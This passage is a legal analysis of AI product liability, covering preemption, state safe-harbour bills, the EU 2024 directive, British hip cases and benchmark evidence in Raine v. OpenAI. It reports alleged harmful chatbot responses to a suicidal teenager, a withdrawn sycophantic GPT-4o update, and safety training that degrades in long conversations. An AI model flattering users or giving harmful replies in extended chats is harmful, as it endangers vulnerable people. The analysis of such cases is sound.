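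A federal standard that offers a choice between safety features does not always block a lawsuit over that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the same federal standard let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats. The court allowed a claim over a lap belt because preserving the choice was not an important aim of the standard. If a federal agency told AI developers to try several kinds of safeguard so that it could compare the results, *Geier* might protect a developer that had chosen one of them. A rule that chatbots must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests would be different, because it would set only a minimum, and a jury that expected 99% would not be obstructing it.

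For medical devices, Congress expressly barred states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones. The plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had allowed the device onto the market because it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. That kind of review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full safety review, and did not assess whether the older device was safe. The Supreme Court let the plaintiff's design claim proceed because the FDA had never required the pacemaker to have any particular design.

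In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The device had passed the FDA's full review, in which the agency weighs benefits against risks. The maker then had to keep to the approved design and needed the FDA's permission for any change that affected safety. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury could not demand a safer design, because that would add a state requirement to the federal one. A patient could still sue if the maker had departed from what the FDA approved.

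These two decisions already matter for AI, because most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the shorter equivalence route, which *Lohr* covers. The EU exemption for general-purpose models that are "similarly safe or safer" also rests on a comparison with an older product. If Congress adopted a similar exemption, *Lohr* would be a good reason not to let it displace injury claims. Full approval would be a stronger basis for displacing them, but it would fit chatbots badly, because a company that wanted the protection Medtronic had in *Riegel* would probably need official permission to change its chatbot's safety features.

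### AI laws in force or about to start

The AI statutes in Texas, Colorado and California give developers very little protection against claims by people they injure. None makes protection depend on a benchmark score.

Texas's AI act, *H.B. No. 149*, has applied since January 2026. It forbids a fairly narrow set of uses, such as intentionally developing a chatbot that has sexual conversations while impersonating a child. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, though licensing agencies can impose some sanctions. The act presumes that companies used reasonable care, without requiring them to do anything to earn that presumption.

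The statute also gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback or by following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review counts too, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The defence therefore depends on how the company found the violation, and a company could qualify with a very bad test result as easily as with a good one.

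This gives companies a good incentive to look for faults, but the text of the defence does not require them to fix what they find. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general warns them. That provision would have little purpose if finding the violation were always enough for a defence, so a court may be reluctant to read the defence literally. The defence also applies only to the attorney general's action for penalties. Someone injured by a chatbot in Texas would sue under ordinary injury law, and the company could not use this defence against them.

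That may change, because the act created an advisory council whose tasks include recommending changes to Chapter 82 of the state's civil code. Chapter 82 covers product liability and contains the presumption in *Milburn*.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a defence for companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. That act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

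A company with no general duty of care under the act has less need of a presumption that it was careful. It now benefits from disclosing, keeping records and correcting mistakes promptly. The version before the legislature in early May required the attorney general to give companies 60 days to fix a problem, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The new law also voids contract clauses that would pass on the cost of a company's own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026).

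### How California's safe harbour disappeared

California's SB 813 originally included a safe harbour but became law in September 2026 without one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving "civil immunity" for harm caused by an AI model that a private organisation had certified. The attorney general would have chosen the certifying organisations. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the protection as an affirmative defence that did not cover intentional misconduct.

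By May 2025 the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This presumption was weaker than Texas's because an injured person could have argued that it did not apply to a strict liability claim for defective design.

Later versions dropped the presumption too. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor must propose the benchmarks and methods it will use. It can charge the company it examines, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor.

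In an injury case, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This adds little to existing California law, which already lets juries consider compliance with technical standards when they weigh a design. The wording also favors neither side. If an auditor warned a developer about self-harm conversations and was ignored, the injured person would want the jury to see the audit.

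Fathom, an organisation that backed SB 813, still supports the original idea. Its co-founder told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) to expect similar bills in other states. Companies would volunteer for certification in a particular area, such as children's safety, and get some protection from liability in return. The Ohio General Assembly has received a bill to license verification organisations, *H. B. No. 628*. Steptoe's tracker of state AI laws (2026) lists a Virginia measure on the subject among those enacted by August.

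### Bills that would limit injury claims

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers of AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A patient or client harmed by a tool's mistake could not sue the developer if the developer had published a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, explained the tool's known limitations, and kept this information up to date. The bill would not protect reckless developers.

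A developer that published a score of 60% would qualify just as easily as one that published 97%. The doctor is meant to read the documents, decide whether to trust the tool, and answer to the patient for that decision. This is reasonable if the documents report how often the tool makes the kind of mistake that matters to that doctor. If they report an average over thousands of unrelated questions, the doctor takes on the risk without being able to judge it.

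Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers against claims for much larger disasters. Its "critical harms" include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This protection also depends on publishing the reports, not on what they conclude. Steptoe's August list of enacted laws includes a different Illinois safety act but not this one.

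It is odd to remove liability for carelessness from the worst accidents, because if an ordinary careless mistake kills 100 people, each family has as strong a claim to compensation as if only one person had died. A developer may want a limit because it might well be unable to pay for a disaster on that scale. A compulsory insurance fund would address that problem without leaving the families with nothing.

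### A model bill that rejects safe harbours

Some proposals would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Vermont's *H.792* (2026) would set liability standards and describes AI systems as products.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for states to copy. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, treats the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Under it, complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider, among other factors, whether testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence, and whether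 the developer tested again after significant changes.

Under this bill, a score of 97% would be evidence, much as it is in most states now. The larger change is that developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, which could help an injured person use unfavorable results against them. If relevant records were missing, the court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case.

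Tsalidis leaves developers with a difficulty, because "reasonable" testing could mean almost anything until courts have decided some cases. A company could not tell in advance from the bill whether 3,000 self-harm conversations were enough.

### What safe harbours do to incentives

The usual argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers certainty. A developer that knows exactly which test will protect it can budget for the test and get insurance more easily. Without a safe harbour, a jury judges the developer's precautions after someone has been hurt, when the missing precaution looks obvious.

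A better argument is that legal protection can make developers more willing to test. A thorough test produces a list of failures, which a claimant's lawyer can read to a jury. The Riegel textile company was badly hurt by its own staff's memos about flannelette. A developer might therefore conclude that it is safer not to test. Texas's defence for violations found through testing removes some of that fear, at least for state penalties. Tsalidis's rule on missing records addresses the same problem by making it riskier not to test.

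The main argument against safe harbours is that they can remove a developer's reason to fix a danger the test misses. Suppose a certified developer discovers that a $5 million improvement would prevent injuries for which it would otherwise pay $20 million. Without protection, it would make the improvement, but with complete immunity it would save $5 million by doing nothing, and the injured people would bear the $20 million loss. A rebuttable presumption may not be much better. If claimants overcame it often enough to recover 10% of their losses, the developer would expect to pay $2 million, still less than the cost of the improvement. The improvement would save the developer money only if claimants recovered more than 25%.

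A voluntary safe harbour may also attract the wrong companies. Suppose certification costs $2 million and removes all liability. A careful company that expects $1 million in claims has no financial reason to apply, while a careless one that expects $30 million has a strong reason. This does no harm if the certifier can tell the two apart, but if the careless company can pass, the scheme protects the company whose product is more likely to cause harm. Careful companies might still apply to reassure customers, but the legal protection would be worth less to them than to careless ones.

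Setting standards early makes all this harder for AI. Hurwitz and Lu observe that companies and governments want AI standards unusually early in the technology's life, largely for legal certainty. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should judge compliance. If a legislature writes today's benchmark into a statute, developers may still be claiming the statute's protection years after every model can pass the benchmark.

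### Protection that expires

An expiry date can keep a statute from protecting products under an outdated standard, but the right length depends on the product. Texas's AI act lets companies try out systems for up to 36 months while the state waives certain licences and rules, and the state can extend the trial for good reason. Three years may be sensible for a medical device, but it is a very long time for a chatbot, whose developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. It would be better to tie protection to the version that passed, so that a significant change would end the protection until the developer repeated the test.

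A statute also needs a date for judging compliance. Texas's product liability presumption depends on the standards that applied when the company made the product. This works for a minivan, which the maker cannot redesign after selling it. A developer can change a chatbot every day, so compliance should be judged as of the date of the conversation that caused the harm. The presumption dropped from SB 813 came close to this. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it applied only if the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, and that certifiers had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements.

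Excluding known risks is also sensible but harder to draft. If protection ends when the developer learns of a danger, the developer has a reason not to investigate complaints. The legislature can also exclude dangers that the developer should have known about, but then a court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have discovered, which is the question the safe harbour was supposed to avoid.

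Limiting what the protection covers seems more promising. A developer that passed a suitable independent test, reported the failures and corrected them by a deadline could be exempt from state penalties and punitive damages, while still having to compensate anyone its product injured. The developer would have less certainty than under full immunity, but it would no longer risk punishment for looking for faults and would still have a financial reason to fix dangers the test missed.

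## Test compliance in European and British product liability

Passing a safety test does not protect a manufacturer from European product liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by their defective products. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The directive contains no presumption that a product meeting every rule is free of defects.

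### Products and injuries covered

The directive originally applied to products launched "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive it replaces covered only those launched before that date. A product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in the new directive to 8 December.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. However, a chatbot launched in 2025 should come under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) if its developer later changes it substantially. The new directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, treat a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes through an update or the system's continued learning.

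According to the recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, but information is not. A developer might therefore argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot, by contrast, generates its advice by running software, and the recitals mention both AI systems and damage that software causes "through its execution". Treating the advice as the output of a product therefore seems the better reading, but the courts have not settled the question.

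The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify. If the hiring software in the earlier EU example wrongly rejected an applicant, that person could not sue under this directive, whatever the software's accuracy score. Many uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring and exam marking, mostly cause these excluded kinds of harm.

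### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular victim. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, any ability of the product to keep learning after release, and "relevant product safety requirements".

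According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A claimant cannot rely only on a rival's better score either, because under Article 7(3) the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective. A rival's 99.7% refusal rate could still be one of the relevant circumstances, since it may affect what the public can expect.

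The table shows how different kinds of test evidence should work under the directive.

| What the evidence shows | Effect in court |
|---|---|
| The product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer can rebut it |
| The product met every compulsory safety rule | The court takes this into account, but the claimant can still prove a defect |
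| The product passed or failed a voluntary benchmark | The result is one circumstance among others |
| The manufacturer withheld test records that the court ordered it to disclose | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer can rebut it |
| The law required the very feature that made the product defective | The manufacturer is not liable |

Harmonised standards belong in the second row, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements of the AI Act, and the directive contains no presumption that a compliant product is safe enough. The result resembles the rule in section 4 of the American Third Restatement.

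### Which breaches count

The presumption in Article 10(2)(b) requires a breach of "mandatory product safety requirements", and it is unclear which parts of the AI Act qualify. In *Product Risks Today* (2026), the law firm Freshfields separates requirements for the product itself, such as accuracy, robustness and data quality, from duties about company procedures, such as risk management and documentation. Freshfields doubts that breaching a procedural duty makes a product defective, because the product might still be safe.

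This distinction is sensible, but Freshfields does not keep to it. Later in the same article, the firm gives failure to maintain a risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption. The recitals expressly include one borderline case, a product that lacks the means to log its own operation where the law requires it. Logging produces records, but the ability to log is a feature of the product, so including this case is consistent with the firm's original distinction.

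The presumption will have limited use at first because the AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until those requirements apply, claimants will have to rely more on other safety laws or prove the defect directly.

### Getting the test records

A claimant usually knows what the product did to them but not how the manufacturer tested it. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from its data. For an AI system, a useful request might cover the individual test responses, the version tested, and results from variants the company decided not to release.

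The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is 300,000 model outputs. A company that refuses to disclose its tests faces the same presumption of defect as one whose product broke a safety rule, so it may be no better off withholding a bad score than disclosing it.

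Under Article 10(4), if technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court must presume that element once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Because the claimant still needs evidence of likelihood, and the recitals state that the rule is meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof, Freshfields goes too far in calling it a reversal in practice.

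### The narrow defence for following the law

A manufacturer has a complete defence under Article 11 if the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. According to the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. If a law required every dosing app to use a particular formula, and the formula was wrong for children, an app's maker could use this defence.

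Most test requirements would not support the compliance defence, because a minimum score leaves the developer free to do better. Voluntary standards should not support it either, because the manufacturer could have chosen another way to comply.

### A compliant app that injures someone

In an invented example set in 2029, a company sells an app that advises people with diabetes on their insulin. The app is a medical device and a high-risk AI system, and a notified body has approved it. In testing, the app gave safe advice in all 3,000 cases, each a single question.

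Marta asks the app how much insulin to take with dinner. Over the next few messages she mentions that she has been vomiting and can't eat, then asks whether she should still take it. The app recommends the same dose. Her blood sugar drops, and she faints and fractures her skull.

Marta's lawyers cannot show that the app broke a safety rule, so that presumption does not apply. They obtain the company's test records, which contain no case in which a user's condition changed during a conversation. Their expert runs 100 such conversations, and the app recommends a dangerous dose in 22 of them.

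This should be enough to prove a defect. Illness is an ordinary part of life with diabetes, and the public is entitled to expect an insulin app to react when a user reports it. Given zero failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%, but only for single questions. If the court finds the app defective, it must presume that the defect caused the injury, because fainting from low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin.

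The company has three possible defences, and all of them look weak:

- **Legal compliance.** No law required the app to ignore Marta's later messages.
- **A later defect.** The company might claim that the fault appeared only after an update. Article 11(2) rules this out for software that remains under the manufacturer's control.
- **An undiscoverable defect.** The company would have to prove that nobody could have found the fault with the most advanced knowledge available. Yu and colleagues had already pointed out in 2026 that most safety benchmarks test isolated exchanges, so a company in 2029 could hardly call longer conversations an unknown problem. (Member states can also remove this defence for some products.)

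The approval and the 3,000 results could still help the company defeat a claim from someone who asked a single question and received the correct dose but became ill for another reason. They would also make it harder for Marta to argue that the app handled ordinary requests poorly. But if the app had lacked the logging function that the AI Act requires, Marta could have relied on a presumption that it was defective, even though a log would not have prevented her fall.

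### National laws and the withdrawn directive

An EU directive generally takes effect through national laws, and for this one member states had to pass them by 9 December 2026. Germany, the largest member state, scheduled its parliament's final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The governing coalition announced in a press release that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) told German consumers to expect the new rules for apps and AI systems from 9 December.

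Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but that five days before the directive's deadline the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Delay matters to claimants because they cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and an injured person who lost out might have to sue the state.

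The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people who sue for negligence or other fault, including over discrimination. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault caused the harm. Without it, the rejected job applicant has to rely on national law.

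Some politicians want to revive the proposal. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's answer misses part of the problem, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate the people those companies harm. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, adds that responsibility is difficult to assign when several companies contribute to one system.

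### Britain's hip-replacement cases

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act was written for physical goods, and it is doubtful whether it covers an online chatbot. Three cases about artificial hips show how British courts treat standards and official approval.

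Anthony Wilkes received an artificial hip in January 2007, and it fractured three years later. In *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), Mr Justice Hickinbottom of the High Court decided that the hip was not defective. He treated regulatory approval and compliance with standards as relevant, but not as an automatic defence. They could carry considerable weight where a public authority had set the required level of safety or an independent body had examined the product with full information.

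*Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), a note from Crown Office Chambers, which represented DePuy, describes the judgment as a departure from *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). In the 2001 case, patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions won, and the judge refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection. Hickinbottom, the judge in *Wilkes*, took a more flexible view, in which the cost and practicality of a safer design can also matter. The law firm Pinsent Masons advised manufacturers that the *Wilkes* decision showed the benefit of conforming to industry standards.

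According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, 312 patients in *Gee v DePuy* (2018) sued over metal-on-metal hips that they blamed for damaging the surrounding tissue, and the court examined six lead claims. The judgment discusses regulations and standards under "legally relevant circumstances", along with avoidability, cost, and the balance of risks and benefits. DePuy won because the patients failed to prove that these hips were materially more likely to fail within ten years than the alternatives, not simply because regulators had approved them. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, expected the decision to interest industries outside medicine too.

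In the Scottish case *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), John Hastings argued that his metal-on-metal hip was defective because the regulator had issued an alert about that type of hip and the manufacturer had withdrawn it from sale. The UK Supreme Court accepted that such facts could suggest a defect, but ruled against him because the statistical evidence gave no reliable basis for concluding that the hip failed more often than it should have. Similarly, under the new EU directive, courts must consider recalls, but a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

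In *Gee* and *Hastings*, the courts gave more weight to how often the product failed in patients than to a regulator's view of it. They could do this because Britain keeps a national register of joint replacements. A court judging a chatbot would have no comparable record, so it might rely more on test results than these courts needed to.

The reasoning in *Wilkes* also suggests that courts should distinguish between kinds of approval. A notified body's review of Marta's insulin app would deserve some weight. Self-assessment, which the AI Act allows for most high-risk uses, would deserve much less because no independent body has examined the product. A developer's score for its own chatbot on its own 300 questions would deserve even less. A British claimant in Marta's position could obtain test records through ordinary court disclosure, but the 1987 Act would not require the court to presume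 a defect even if the app had broken a safety rule.

The Law Commission of England and Wales agreed in 2025 to review the 1987 Act, including how well it suits software and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Final recommendations would follow, and Parliament would then have to legislate, so British courts will probably apply the 1987 test to AI products for some years.

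## Benchmark results in lawsuits over harm from AI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are using OpenAI's own benchmark scores as evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot, which was then running the model GPT-4o. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their original *Complaint* (2025) included strict liability and negligence claims over the chatbot's design and the lack of warnings. No court appears to have decided whether the family's account of Adam's conversations, or of OpenAI's conduct, is true.

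### Two scores for the same model

The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months after Adam's death. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o had a 100% success rate on self-harm instructions when testers gave it one prompt at a time, but 73.5% when the user and the model exchanged several messages. The Raines argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with isolated prompts, and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

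OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released the same month for two other models, also gives GPT-4o 100% on the first test and 73.5% on the second. But the 100% covers self-harm intent and self-harm instructions together, while the 73.5% covers instructions alone. GPT-4o scored 84.9% on intent in the multi-turn test, so a like-for-like comparison would show a smaller drop, though still a large one.

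The Raines describe the scores as rates of "identifying" self-harm content, but OpenAI's tests used another language model to judge whether each response was unsafe under company policy. A chatbot could pass with a bland reply that missed the user's distress, or recognise the distress and still fail. The scores also depend on the policy. The Raines allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025, yet both tests still had self-harm categories that August, so a court would need to find out which rules the grader applied.

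The tests differ in difficulty as well as in the number of messages. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models got nearly everything right on the single-prompt set, and the company planned to stop publishing the results. It based the newer set on conversations typical of real use and deliberately made it more challenging. The drop from 100% to 73.5% therefore reflects both longer conversations and harder material. An expert could separate the two effects by giving GPT-4o the same requests with and without the earlier messages.

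GPT-4o's benchmark score of 73.5% does not mean that it responded dangerously in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. OpenAI cautions in a later system card that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average use.

The score may also come from a different version of GPT-4o than the one Adam used between September 2024 and April 2025, because OpenAI's comparisons for the August card used the latest versions of models already in service. In the spring of 2025, for instance, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users excessively. The April version might have scored better or worse. If OpenAI still has it, the Raines could request access to test it during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

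The system card is weaker evidence about what OpenAI did before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, because a company may run tests that it never publishes. The Raines also allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to launch a day before Google presented a rival model. OpenAI's internal records should establish what tests it ran and whether this allegation is true.

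### The moderation tool

The Raines also cite OpenAI's Moderation API, which gives messages and images a probability score for categories such as self-harm. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's documentation put the tool's accuracy on self-harm content at up to 99.8%, but the tool gave Adam's last image a self-harm risk of 0%.

This contrast is striking but proves less than the first. The 99.8% summarises results on many items, while the 0% is an estimate for one image. A tool that is right 99.8% of the time still gets two in every 1,000 items wrong. "Up to" also suggests that 99.8% was the best result, which may not have been for photographs.

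Accuracy can be a poor measure of detection when the target is rare. If 20 out of 10,000 messages concern self-harm, a tool that never flags anything is right about the other 9,980, so it is 99.8% accurate even though it misses all 20. OpenAI may have used a test set with many more self-harm items, in which case 99.8% would be impressive. The Raines' experts should ask what share of the dangerous items the tool caught.

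The messages that the tool did catch may be more important than the image it missed. The Raines allege that the tool flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. If so, detection often worked, and the main failure was in how the systems responded to the flags, which a better detection score would not have fixed. Unless OpenAI's systems recorded the flags while Adam was alive, as his parents allege they did, the flags are not evidence of what the company could have known.

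### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies liability. In the answer it filed in November 2025, it attributed Adam's death to misuse of ChatGPT and cited terms of use that barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A single-prompt test can mislead in such a case, because a grader who saw only the responses that directed him to seek help would probably have passed them all, whatever ChatGPT wrote later in the same conversations.

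On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint* quotes the company's acknowledgement that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This acknowledgement is more useful to the family than either benchmark score because it describes how the product behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI added in the post that it had learned this "over time", which does not establish whether it knew before April 2025.

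The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, coordinated *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. The Raines opposed coordination, which OpenAI supported. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on the merits or on whether jurors may see the scores.

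The claimants who asked the Superior Court of California to combine the cases argued that they involve the same product and even the same version of it, so one ruling on the GPT-4o scores could affect all of them. They also alleged more broadly that OpenAI sold ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", which they could prove without relying on any particular score.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, which state attorneys general filed on 14 October, accusing the company of insufficient safety testing and unfounded safety claims. Four private suits filed the same day are expected to join the coordinated proceeding. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may consider much of the same evidence separately and could disagree about what it proves.

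### How a score reaches the jury

To be admitted as evidence, a benchmark score has to be relevant, meaning it makes a disputed fact more or less likely. GPT-4o's self-harm scores are easily relevant in *Raine*, whereas its score on a mathematics test would not be. The rule against hearsay (statements made outside court) should not stop the Raines from putting the system card in evidence, because a party's own statements can generally be used against it. If OpenAI wants to use the same card to prove that ChatGPT was safe, it will normally need a witness who can explain the test and be cross-examined about it.

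That witness will usually be an expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. An expert testifying about the multi-turn scores would probably be asked how many conversations the test contained, which version of GPT-4o was tested, and how often the automated grader agreed with clinicians.

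*Raine* is in state court, so Rule 702 doesn't apply to it directly. California judges make a similar check under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires them to exclude expert opinions based on speculation or on material that doesn't support those opinions.

If a party presents a test as a re-creation of an accident, the conditions must be substantially similar to those of the accident. A test that only illustrates a general principle can differ more, as long as jurors won't mistake it for a re-enactment. In the flannelette case, the film of the burning pyjamas matched the accident fairly closely. Neither GPT-4o test matches Adam's use of ChatGPT that closely. He had thousands of chats with it over about seven months, and it stored details about him and used them in later replies. A test conversation with several rounds is only slightly more like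 this than a single prompt is.

Before releasing its GPT-5.3 Instant model, OpenAI introduced better tests, which simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. An expert in *Raine* could go further by replaying Adam's own messages to the chatbot version he used, perhaps 100 times because a chatbot's responses vary. Dangerous responses in 60 of the replays would be strong evidence of a design problem. If only one replay produced a dangerous response, OpenAI could argue that it was a rare accident, although even rare accidents will recur in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

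A judge can still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors could wrongly take "100% on self-harm" to mean that ChatGPT never gives a harmful response, and "73.5%" to mean that it fails a quarter of the people who confide in it. It would be better to admit both numbers, since each corrects the impression the other gives, and to have the judge explain what the tests covered.

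No American court appears to have ruled on a safety benchmark in a chatbot injury case. The closest well-known verdict is in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2019, a Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla blamed him for pressing the accelerator and argued that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

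The verdict is a limited guide because much of the argument was about the driver's conduct and Tesla's marketing. But Tesla's claim about cars made in 2019 was at least about the conditions of that crash. A figure for average miles between crashes would have been less helpful, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways and this car ran off the end of a road at a junction.

### Tests published after the injury

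A test carried out after an injury can help prove that a safer design, or a better test, was feasible earlier, but it does not by itself prove that the manufacturer knew of the danger earlier. *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeal over a scissor lift that tipped over, supports using later tests to show feasibility. *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), from Mississippi's Court of Appeals, illustrates the limit. Liability under Mississippi's product liability statute depends on what a manufacturer knew or should have known when the product left its control, and the manufacturer could not have learned of a danger from a test result that did not yet exist.

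The August 2025 scores help the Raines on feasibility, because testing a chatbot with several messages in a row required no new invention. OpenAI's staff could have typed such conversations in early 2024, and language models could already grade the responses. OpenAI could object that a large, realistic test set takes time to build, but jurors can weigh that burden against the danger.

It is harder to decide whether a safer model was feasible. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 90.1% on the multi-turn test of self-harm instructions, compared with 73.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released o4-mini five days after Adam died, so it must already have known how to build it. But o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it responds, and the Raines would have to show that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o as safe without spoiling it for ordinary users.

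OpenAI compared a version of GPT-5 from 15 August 2025 with one from 3 October. The score on self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, and the score on a new test of responses to mental health problems rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The second result suggests that OpenAI could make a large improvement within about seven weeks, though some of the gain may be specific to the test. But the mental health test did not exist when the August version launched, so the 27.3% score is not evidence that OpenAI knew the score then.

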